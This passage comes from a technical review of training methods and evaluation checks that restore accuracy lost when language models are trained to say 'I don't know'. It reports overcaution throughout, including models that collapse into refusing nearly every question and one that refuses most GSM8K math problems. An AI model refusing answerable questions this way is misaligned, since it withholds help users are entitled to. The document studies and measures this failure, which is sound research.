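| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 71.6 / 27.1 | 61.4 / 6.3 | 67.9 / 8.6 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BioASQ | 55.8 / 43.9 | 39.0 / 4.0 | 57.7 / 9.5 | 0.29 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-c | 81.7 / 18.0 | 71.9 / 10.0 | 80.0 / 10.9 | 0.11 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
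| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 23.0 / 44.5 | 11.9 / 5.1 | 26.3 / 24.2 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 49.7 / 33.3 | 39.2 / 8.6 | 51.7 / 17.4 | 0.70 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BioASQ | 43.2 / 35.0 | 25.2 / 7.0 | 43.0 / 21.8 | 0.83 | 1.6 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-c | 88.0 / 11.1 | 83.6 / 8.2 | 87.2 / 10.5 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 1.1 |

KARL gave fewer wrong answers for each correct answer it recovered than either alternative in all eight comparisons, though the margin was small on two of Qwen's tests. On Natural Questions, Llama answered 24.8% of questions correctly and 18.4% wrongly after refusal-aware tuning. With KARL instead, the share of correct answers was 17.9 points higher and the share of wrong answers was slightly lower.

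The ternary models were too cautious even by the scoring used to train them, in which each wrong answer cancels a correct one. By that scoring, Llama gets 26.0 on Natural Questions after KARL and 23.4 after ternary training. KARL also scores higher on six of the other seven tests. The exception is Qwen on Natural Questions, which scores 2.1 after KARL and 6.8 after ternary training because most of the additional answers it gave after KARL were wrong.

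The next table shows how much of this came from stage one. The results are for Llama on Natural Questions.

| Share of stage-one questions with the binary reward | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no separate first stage) | 36.0 | 14.0 | 50.0 |
| 25% | 42.4 | 22.1 | 35.5 |
| 50% | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
| 75% | 39.3 | 13.7 | 47.0 |
| 100% | 55.5 | 44.5 | 0 |
| 50%, without stage two | 50.6 | 31.4 | 18.0 |

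Without the binary reward, KARL was hardly better than the ternary reward on this test, giving 1.1 points more correct answers and 2.5 points more wrong ones. Using the binary reward for half of the stage-one questions added 6.7 points of accuracy, with 0.40 additional wrong answers for each additional correct one. But on BioASQ, the solvability scores alone raised accuracy from 39.0% to 52.7%, which was most of KARL's total gain. The researchers did not combine stage one with an ordinary ternary reward in stage two. Doing so would have separated the two effects more clearly.

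The model answered fewer questions with a 75% share of binary reward than with 50%, although more binary reward should encourage answering, so small differences in this table may be chance. The jump at 100%, the run in which refusals disappeared and never returned, is too large to be chance.

Extending stage one from half of training to three-quarters raised correct answers by 1.2 points and wrong answers by 7.3 points, or 6.1 additional wrong answers for each additional correct one.

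### TIAR and the share of correct attempts

TIAR, which Pan and colleagues released in May 2026, uses the success rate in a group where KARL uses a yes-or-no label. If p is the share of correct answers among the attempts, leaving out refusals, the refusal reward is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p.

The first term is the loss that refusing avoids, and the second is the gain it gives up. The reward for refusing is 0.5 if one attempt in four is correct and −0.5 if three in four are correct.

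Changing the reward directly also weakened the signal for correct answers, so Pan and colleagues first compute the usual GRPO advantages with a refusal reward of 0. They then add 1 − 2p to each refusal's advantage and leave the other advantages unchanged. The table shows this for a group with four attempts and four refusals.

| Correct attempts | p | Added to each refusal | Refusal's advantage before | After |
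|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | +0.5 | +0.38 | +0.88 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.38 | −0.88 |

TIAR strengthens the existing push without changing its direction, so the answering threshold stays at 0.5. If all the attempts are wrong, TIAR adds a full point to the reward for every refusal. This strengthens the push toward refusal in the groups that start the collapse into refusing everything.

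No such collapse occurred in the published runs, but they lasted only 20 steps and used questions that came with retrieved documents. For Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with the plain ternary reward. TIAR had a better F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model refuses with the share of its refusals that are justified, on 17 of 31 datasets. If either method were equally likely to win on each dataset, TIAR would win at least 17 more than a third of the time. A weaker version, which added 0.3 × (1 − 2p), lowered accuracy on one set of time-sensitive questions from 54% to 37%, while a weight of 0.5 raised it to 56%. With a single run per setting, these results give little reason to expect TIAR to recover lost answers.

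### FiSCoRe and agreement between answers

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, An and Xu (2025) judge each answer by how many of the model's other answers to the same question agree with it. Their method, FiSCoRe, has the model write an answer followed by "sure" or "unsure", and treats "unsure" as a refusal. It samples ten replies and groups the answers by meaning. If at least five replies share an answer, the model earns a point for calling it "sure". Otherwise, it earns the point for "unsure". A correct answer earns a separate reward whichever label it has.

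Suppose seven of the ten replies give the same wrong answer and three give the correct one. The confidence reward favors "sure" for the wrong answer and "unsure" for the correct one. Only the accuracy reward works against this, by making the correct answer more common. Without the accuracy reward, the model learned to earn points more easily by giving wrong answers that varied from reply to reply and calling them all "unsure", which meant it refused almost everything.

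An and Xu trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts. The table compares its accuracy with two methods that rely on semantic entropy, which gives one uncertainty value to the whole question.

| Training | Pararel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 68.4 | 37.1 | 65.3 |
| Supervised, entropy labels | 45.9 | 24.0 | 9.4 | 9.2 |
| GRPO, entropy reward | 35.1 | 47.3 | 13.0 | 46.4 |
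| FiSCoRe | 59.4 | 61.7 | 21.7 | 52.4 |

FiSCoRe kept far more correct answers than the supervised method on the three unfamiliar datasets, but An and Xu note that it also tended to hallucinate more there. On TriviaQA and SciQ, it gave more correct answers than GRPO and had slightly higher F1 scores for refusals. The gain on Pararel came partly from learning, since FiSCoRe's accuracy there ended above that of the untrained model. The published accuracy and F1 scores are not enough to work out how many extra hallucinations came with each recovered answer.

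### AWA-RL for search agents

A search agent looks up evidence in several steps before it replies, and refusing lets it skip those steps. Such agents rarely say they don't know without special training, as *BAPO* (2026) also reports, but a small reward for refusing can make them refuse almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for a refusal. These rewards should lead the model to refuse only questions it has less than a 5% chance of getting right. Instead, it refused 99.9% of the test questions and got none right. With no reward for refusing, it got 49.3% right.

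A model that had first learned to search from 5,000 worked examples did not collapse. With a refusal reward of 0.2, it refused 23.9% of the questions. Early in training, a model that cannot yet search well produces many groups without a correct answer, and in those groups GRPO's scaling makes a refusal reward of 0.05 count as much as one of 0.5.

Their method, AWA-RL, sets a separate reward for each question:

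1. Before training the model to refuse, measure its success rate p on each training question. Raise any rate below 0.05 to 0.05.
2. Set the basic refusal reward to 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1. A smaller γ means a smaller reward for refusing.
3. Compare the share of refusals in each training batch with the share these rewards imply. If the model refuses too often, lower the reward toward −1. If it refuses too rarely, raise it toward 1.

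For a question that the model gets right 25% of the time, a γ of 0.2 gives a refusal reward of 0.24, almost the same as the average reward for answering. If the expected share of refusals is 25% and the actual share reaches 70%, step 3 lowers this reward to about −0.5. Refusing then scores below a wrong answer, which makes the model go back to attempting answers before refusals take over. The correction has to act early, because once all replies are refusals, even a reward of −1 has no effect.

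The table shows results for the model that had already learned to search, averaged over three sets of questions that require combining several facts. The answering thresholds do not include the correction in step 3.

| Courage factor γ | Answering threshold | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) | Extra wrong per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 45.8 | 15.9 | 38.3 | |
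| 0.5 | 0.38 | 48.4 | 21.0 | 30.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 50.9 | 26.6 | 22.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.125 | 0.19 | 54.5 | 33.0 | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 | 15 |

The refusal rate followed γ closely, which is unusual among the rewards tested so far. Compared with the fixed refusal reward of 0.2, AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 gave 4.1 points more correct answers and 0.6 points more wrong ones, or 0.15 extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. The advantage was smaller at stricter settings, where moving from a fixed reward of 0.4 to AWA-RL with γ = 0.5 added 1.1 wrong answers for each extra correct one.

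AWA-RL also prevented collapse without the worked examples. With γ = 0.2, the model trained this way got 45.9% right and about 29.5% wrong. Zhang and colleagues did not test the steps separately, so the correction in step 3 may account for most of the effect. Only this correction responds to changes in the model during training, because the success rates in step 1 stay fixed.

### Whether one lucky reply shows what a model knows

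KARL treats a single correct reply as evidence that the model can answer a question. In a group of eight attempts, a question that the model gets right only 10% of the time passes this test 57% of the time. Random guessing passes it 90% of the time on a question with four options, and almost always on a yes-or-no question. KARL trained on open-ended questions, where lucky guesses are rare, so its results provide little evidence about training on multiple-choice questions.

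The rule's threshold for answering depends on how many responses in the group are refusals. In a group with one refusal and seven attempts, the refusal's advantage is +2.65 if every attempt is wrong, −0.38 if one is correct, and −0.58 if two are. Its expected advantage is zero when each attempt has about a 22% chance of being right, or 3.5 wrong answers for every correct one. With seven refusals and one attempt, that point rises to 50%. When a model rarely refuses, KARL therefore encourages it to answer even if it will probably be wrong, and the rule becomes stricter as refusals increase.

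Larger groups are more likely to contain a lucky answer, so they should make the model answer more often. The researchers tried three group sizes with Llama on Natural Questions. The second column gives the balance point for a group with a single refusal.

| Replies per group | Balance point | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.33 | 32.2 | 12.0 | 56.8 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 |
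| 16 | 0.14 | 41.8 | 16.0 | 42.2 |

Increasing the group size from four replies to eight had the expected effect, adding 0.45 wrong answers for each correct answer recovered. With only four replies, the model often fails to produce an answer it can give, and KARL then rewards it for refusing. Going from eight to sixteen changed little. By then the model refuses about 40% of questions, and when refusals are common, the balance point moves toward 50% whatever the group size. Lucky replies therefore seem to have done less harm than expected from the rule alone.

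The mix of training questions mattered more. When KARL trained the model on questions it initially got right about 10% of the time, the model ended with 43.0% right answers and 18.4% wrong ones, close to the main result. When the training questions were ones it initially got right about 90% of the time, it ended with 48.5% right, 51.0% wrong and almost no refusals. Nearly every group in that second run contained a correct answer, so refusing almost never earned a reward.

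TIAR's estimate is also noisy in small groups. If the model has a 60% chance of answering correctly and makes four attempts, at most one will be correct 18% of the time, and TIAR then wrongly encourages refusing. These errors average out over many groups, because the expected share of correct attempts is still 60%. KARL's errors don't average out, because a single correct answer, even a rare one, makes it penalize refusals across the whole group. The KARL experiments did not include a stricter rule, such as requiring two or three correct attempts.

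FiSCoRe assumes that a model knows an answer if its replies agree, and taking more samples cannot fix this assumption. An and Xu found little improvement beyond ten replies. Tan and colleagues showed that models repeat some errors across samples, and a larger group only makes such an error look more certain. KARL, TIAR and AWA-RL avoid this problem by checking replies against reference answers.

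## Testing whether accuracy was recovered and at what cost

A fix for wrongful refusals can look successful only because the test is narrow or the score gives errors little weight. To guard against this, the checks below use the original model, the over-cautious model that refusal training produced, and the model after the fix.

1. Give all three models the same questions, prompt and grader, and report accuracy, hallucination rate and refusal rate separately.
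2. Follow each question from one model to the next, and count how many refusals became correct answers and how many became wrong ones.
3. Make each model answer the questions it refused.
4. Add a confidence cutoff to the original model so that it refuses as often as the fixed one, then compare their answers.
5. Test unanswerable questions and report them separately.
6. Repeat the test on other kinds of task and with other prompts, including one that doesn't mention refusing.
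7. Combine the rates into one score only at the end, with a weight for errors chosen in advance.

Changing the grader can shift the rates by a few points. When Wei and colleagues graded the same CRAG replies with three different language models, TruthRL's hallucination rate ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%. A fix that changes the rates by only two or three points should therefore be checked with a second grader.

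### Following each question

Overall rates can hide changes that cancel out. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and two tuned versions of it, called A and B here.

| Original model | Tuned model | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 30 | 25 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 10 |
| Right | Refused | 10 | 15 |
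| Wrong | Right | 0 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 5 |
| Wrong | Refused | 40 | 40 |

Both versions answer 30 questions correctly, but B gives 15 wrong answers and A gives 20, so B looks better on the three rates. However, B also wrongly refuses more questions than A, and matches A's number of correct answers only by learning five new ones. In version A, ten of the 20 lost answers became refusals and ten became errors. Discouraging refusals would not recover the ten that became errors.

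Scores that focus on refusals can rank the two versions differently. Yang and colleagues average the prudence score with 100 minus the over-conservativeness score, which gives 80 for A and 79.4 for B. The truthful rate defined by Cheng and colleagues should be 70 for both versions, since each has 30 correct answers and 40 justified refusals, but Zhu and colleagues list it as 80 and 75.

In real models, too, a small change in the refusal rate can hide larger changes in which questions the model refuses. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three models 900 questions whose answers were not in the accompanying images. Adding an instruction about unsafe requests lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate by 1.6 percentage points, but the model switched from answering to refusing on 6.3% of the questions and from refusing to answering on 7.9%. Running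 the same model twice with the same prompt shows how much of this switching is random.

Counting individual changes also shows how precise the result is. Suppose a fix turns 50 refusals into 30 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, or 0.67 wrong answers per recovered answer. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.4 to 1.2. With 500 newly answered questions and the same ratio, it narrows to about 0.56 to 0.80. These intervals assume that the questions are independent. Where several questions shared an image, Suresh and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole images.

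### Making the model answer what it refused

The two-pass test in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* prompts the model a second time to answer each question it refused. The second prompt includes ten worked examples, and the grader counts another refusal as wrong.

For a retrained model, the second pass is most useful when compared with the original model's answers. Suppose the original model answered a question correctly and the retrained model refuses it. If the retrained model answers correctly when forced to, its recall of the answer is intact, but if it answers wrongly, training has probably damaged that recall. One forced reply can be right or wrong by luck, so several replies per question give a better estimate.

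The same study combines the two passes into a Refusal Index, which measures how closely a model's chance of refusing a question follows its chance of getting it wrong. The index is a rank correlation, equal to 1 if the model is always more likely to refuse the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

Because each pass gives only one reply per question, the researchers have to estimate these chances indirectly. They assume that two hidden, normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ determine whether the model refuses and whether its answer would be wrong. They find the value of ρ that best fits the counts and calculate

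Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

For example, suppose a model refuses half the questions and would get half of all the questions wrong if it had to answer them all. If it would get two-thirds of the refused questions wrong, ρ is 0.5 and the index is 0.48. The index rises to 0.69 if it would get three-quarters of them wrong.

The researchers tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. Five open models averaged 0.48 on questions drawn from Wikipedia. In the example above, 0.48 means that the model would have correctly answered a third of the questions it refused. The average fell to 0.32 on a mixture that included passages without the answer, and to 0.24 on one that included contradictory passages.

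Prompts asking for more or less caution changed refusal rates much more than they changed the index. Across four such prompts, the standard deviation of accuracy averaged 31% of its mean, compared with 9% for the index. Gemma-3-12B was an exception, with 23% for the index. If a fix raises accuracy but leaves the index unchanged, it has probably made the model answer more often without improving its choice of which questions to refuse. The index cannot replace the three rates, because a model that refuses 5% of questions and one that refuses 95% can have the same index.

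Outsiders usually can't test a commercial model as it was before refusal training, so they can't compare its answers to the same questions before and after. They can still run the two-pass test, which needs only the final model's replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest indexes in the study, while the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 models scored lower than their accuracy would predict. The researchers found no strong link between the index and model size, which is some reason to think results from small models may also hold for larger ones. However, most published training experiments use models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the study did not test whether fixes work equally well on larger models.

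### Comparing with a confidence cutoff

Before crediting a training method, evaluators can check whether the original model would do as well with a simple filter that withholds its least confident answers until its refusal rate matches the retrained model's. Both models then give the same number of answers, so each extra correct answer from one means one fewer wrong answer. Moon traces this kind of comparison to research on selective classification, in which a classifier may decline to label some cases. The filter uses only the order of the confidence estimates, so the result is the same even if they are all too high.

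The model trained to refuse less can score higher than the original either because its answers are better or because it chooses better which questions to refuse. Forcing both models to answer every question separates these two causes, since refusals then can't affect the scores.

| | Right if forced to answer all | Refused | Right among the refused | Correct answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
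| Original with cutoff | 500 | 400 | 80 | 420 | 180 |
| Fixed model | 550 | 400 | 100 | 450 | 150 |

The fixed model gives 30 more correct answers, but it is only about as good at choosing what to refuse as the original model with a cutoff. It refuses 67% of the questions it would get wrong and 18% of those it would get right, while the original with a cutoff refuses 64% and 16%. Its advantage therefore comes from being able to answer more questions correctly.

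Zhang, Wang and colleagues found much the same when they compared TruthRL with confidence cutoffs applied to the models it was trained from, using three models and three sets of factual questions. They estimated confidence in three ways: from the answer's log-probability, the probability the model gave to its answer being true, and semantic entropy. TruthRL's advantage in choosing what to refuse shrank as the confidence estimate improved and largely disappeared against strong estimates, so its remaining advantage came mostly from answering better.

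Sampling several replies and taking the most common one is another useful comparison. When Wei and colleagues tested this on CRAG, taking more samples from the untrained Llama-3.1-8B raised both accuracy and refusals and reduced hallucinations. However, each extra sample increases the compute needed for every question.

Published results sometimes allow a comparison of accuracy at similar refusal rates. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on Natural Questions, the certainty step of CRaFT, the data-selection method described earlier, raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 16.2% to 21.2%. The model then got 38.8% wrong and refused 40.0%. The untuned model, when prompted to admit ignorance, got 20.8% right and 38.6% wrong and refused 40.6%, so the certainty step gained almost nothing over a prompt.

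Full CRaFT did better on MMLU with Llama-3-8B, where it got 53.3% of questions right, got 9.6% wrong and refused 37.1%. The prompted model got 50.0% right and 17.0% wrong, although it refused slightly fewer (33.0%).

### Unanswerable questions and unfamiliar tasks

A fix that gets a model to answer factual questions again may also make it invent answers to unanswerable ones or change how it handles other tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, tested for several of these effects. For short questions, they gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, and made a quarter of the mathematics problems unanswerable.

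The results below are for the version that graded the model's final answers but not its reasoning. SimpleQA contains difficult factual questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition. Cells with two figures give accuracy, then hallucination rate, both in percent.

| Model | TriviaQA | SimpleQA | Unanswerable mathematics, refused (%) | AIME 2024, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, before | 36.5 / 61.5 | 1.9 / 51.1 | 40.6 | 49.2 |
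| MiMo-7B, after | 43.3 / 26.9 | 1.9 / 12.4 | 82.0 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, before | 33.7 / 65.9 | 2.7 / 70.6 | 5.5 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, after | 41.2 / 18.8 | 0.7 / 5.0 | 78.1 | 55.0 |

The training appears to have clearly succeeded for both models on TriviaQA, but Qwen3-4B lost about three-quarters of its few correct answers on SimpleQA, and its AIME score fell by 7.5 points. Wang and colleagues suspect that their training data was worse than Qwen3's original training data. They report only accuracy for AIME, so the drop could have come from refusals or errors.

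Testing early in training could also make the method look more cautious than it is. In MiMo's training, hallucinations fell sharply in the first 40 steps, while most of the gain in accuracy came later.

Testing on a single benchmark can miss the harm refusal-aware tuning does to accuracy. When Wei and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG with retrieved documents, accuracy hardly changed, going from 48.8% to 48.4% after the tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the same method led the model to refuse 91.3% of the questions, and its accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%.

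Ordinary fine-tuning without refusals also cut accuracy on GSM8K to 16.3%, so over-caution may not be the main cause of the drop. The tuned model may have refused many problems that it could no longer solve, which could be tested by forcing it to answer.

*KARL* reports a similar failure on ARC-c, a set of science questions. After refusal-aware tuning on Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B refused 56.8% of the questions in Natural Questions and 87.8% of those in ARC-c. The share of ARC-c questions it answered correctly fell from 81.7% to 10.3%. Qwen2.5-7B refused 45.0% of the ARC-c questions, and the share it answered correctly fell from 88.0% to 52.6%.

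Testing on one additional task may not reveal such problems. After training with the ternary reward, Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3.0% of GSM8K problems. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it refused 28.1%, and its accuracy fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. Training with KARL's changing rewards instead kept accuracy at 62.5%. Compared with the ternary model, the KARL model gave 0.85 more wrong answers for each additional correct answer, while the untrained model gave 1.4 more. For Qwen2.5-7B, the ratios were 0.30 and 0.63.

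### Changes in wording and mixed replies

Some refusals depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained a model on prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they removed the instruction from every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They recommend including the instruction in the system prompt whenever the model is used. A test should therefore use both the prompt that users will encounter and a version without the instruction.

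Giving models the option to abstain can also encourage wrongful refusals. In multiple-choice tests that included "Unknown" as an option, *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that models abstained on 34.5% of answerable items and 85.1% of items for which "Unknown" was correct. Their abstentions therefore depended partly on whether the question was answerable, but a test with this option may still overstate how often a model refuses without it.

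Post-training can also produce replies that both refuse and answer, such as "I can't tell from the image, but it is probably Paris." Suresh and colleagues trained three vision-language models using several methods and measured how often this happened, both with and without an instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence. For InternVL3-2B, the higher of the two rates was 1.8% before training, 30.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 33.2% after ORPO. DPO raised the higher rate to 24.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B but to only 6.3% for InternVL3-2B.

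Some replies both refuse and answer, such as "I don't know, but probably Paris", and studies grade them differently. Zhu and colleagues check for refusal phrases first, so they count this reply as a refusal. Yang and colleagues count it as correct if Paris is the right answer. A fix that only turns refusals into mixed replies could appear to recover many answers under Yang and colleagues' rule and none under Zhu and colleagues' rule. Counting mixed replies as a fourth outcome avoids this problem.

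None of the models that Suresh and colleagues trained refused any of 176 requests to explain what was in an image. So the models did not refuse everything, but the requests were too easy to show whether they would wrongly refuse difficult questions that were answerable from an image.

### How composite scores decide the verdict

Three composite scores are common, and they can disagree about which method wins:

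- Truthfulness, which Wei and colleagues use, is accuracy minus the hallucination rate.
- Rely, which Xu and colleagues introduced with RLKF, is (1 − refusal rate) × (1 − hallucination rate) + refusal rate × accuracy.
- The Truthful Helpfulness Score, or THS, which Zhu and colleagues introduced with CRaFT, compares a tuned model with the original one.

Zhu and colleagues define THS as a ratio of areas on a graph of accuracy against errors, but it reduces to

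THS = accuracy − hallucination rate × (original accuracy / original hallucination rate).

A model that refuses questions at random keeps the original ratio of correct to wrong answers and scores 0. A positive score therefore means the tuned model has a higher ratio than the original.

The next table applies all three formulas to results from Zhu and colleagues. The first three rows are for Llama-3-8B on MMLU, and the last two are for Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions.

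| Training | Correct / wrong (%) | Truthfulness | Rely | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, none | 66.8 / 33.1 | 33.7 | 66.9 | 0 |
| Llama-3, plain correctness labels | 63.9 / 21.6 | 42.3 | 76.3 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3, CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 43.7 | 76.6 | 34.0 |
| Llama-2, plain correctness labels | 16.2 / 27.6 | −11.4 | 40.8 | 4.7 |
| Llama-2, certainty step only | 21.2 / 38.8 | −17.6 | 45.2 | 5.2 |

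On MMLU, CRaFT scores 13.6 points higher than plain labels on THS, but only 1.4 points higher on truthfulness and 0.3 on Rely. The THS gap is large because, as noted earlier, THS counts each error about twice on this test. On Natural Questions, the certainty step improves THS and Rely but lowers truthfulness by 6.2 points.

These formulas set different limits on how many wrong answers a fix may add for each correct answer it recovers. Truthfulness improves if this ratio is below 1. THS improves if it is below the original model's ratio of wrong to correct answers, which is 0.50 for Llama-3 on MMLU and 2.4 for Llama-2 on Natural Questions. THS therefore allows more added errors on tests where the original model does worse, whether or not users would accept them.

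On MMLU, switching from CRaFT back to plain labels adds 1.13 wrong answers for each additional correct one. All three scores favor CRaFT, but someone willing to accept 1.2 wrong answers per additional correct one should prefer plain labels.

Rely behaves differently because it has no fixed weight for errors. Its formula simplifies to

Rely = accuracy + refusal rate × (1 − refusal rate).

The second term is largest when a model refuses half of the questions. Above that rate, replacing some refusals with wrong answers raises Rely. At a refusal rate of 83%, for example, turning one percentage point of refusals into wrong answers raises it by about 0.65 points. Zhu and colleagues also criticize how Rely depends on the share of questions answered, although their simplified formula mistakenly replaces accuracy with the share of given answers that are correct.

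This term helps explain why KARL scored so much higher on Rely than the ternary reward did (51.3 against 26.0) for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions. Higher accuracy accounts for 14.4 points of the difference. The other 10.9 come from the lower refusal rate, and KARL would have gained them even if every additional reply had been wrong. As noted earlier, the ternary model scored higher on truthfulness.

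Scoring refusals in several ways shows how far a conclusion depends on their assigned value. Wei and colleagues recalculated truthfulness on CRAG with each refusal worth −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points. TruthRL came first every time, but the lead of refusal-aware tuning over the untrained model fell from 15.3 points when a refusal was worth 0.5 to 4.4 when it was worth −0.5.
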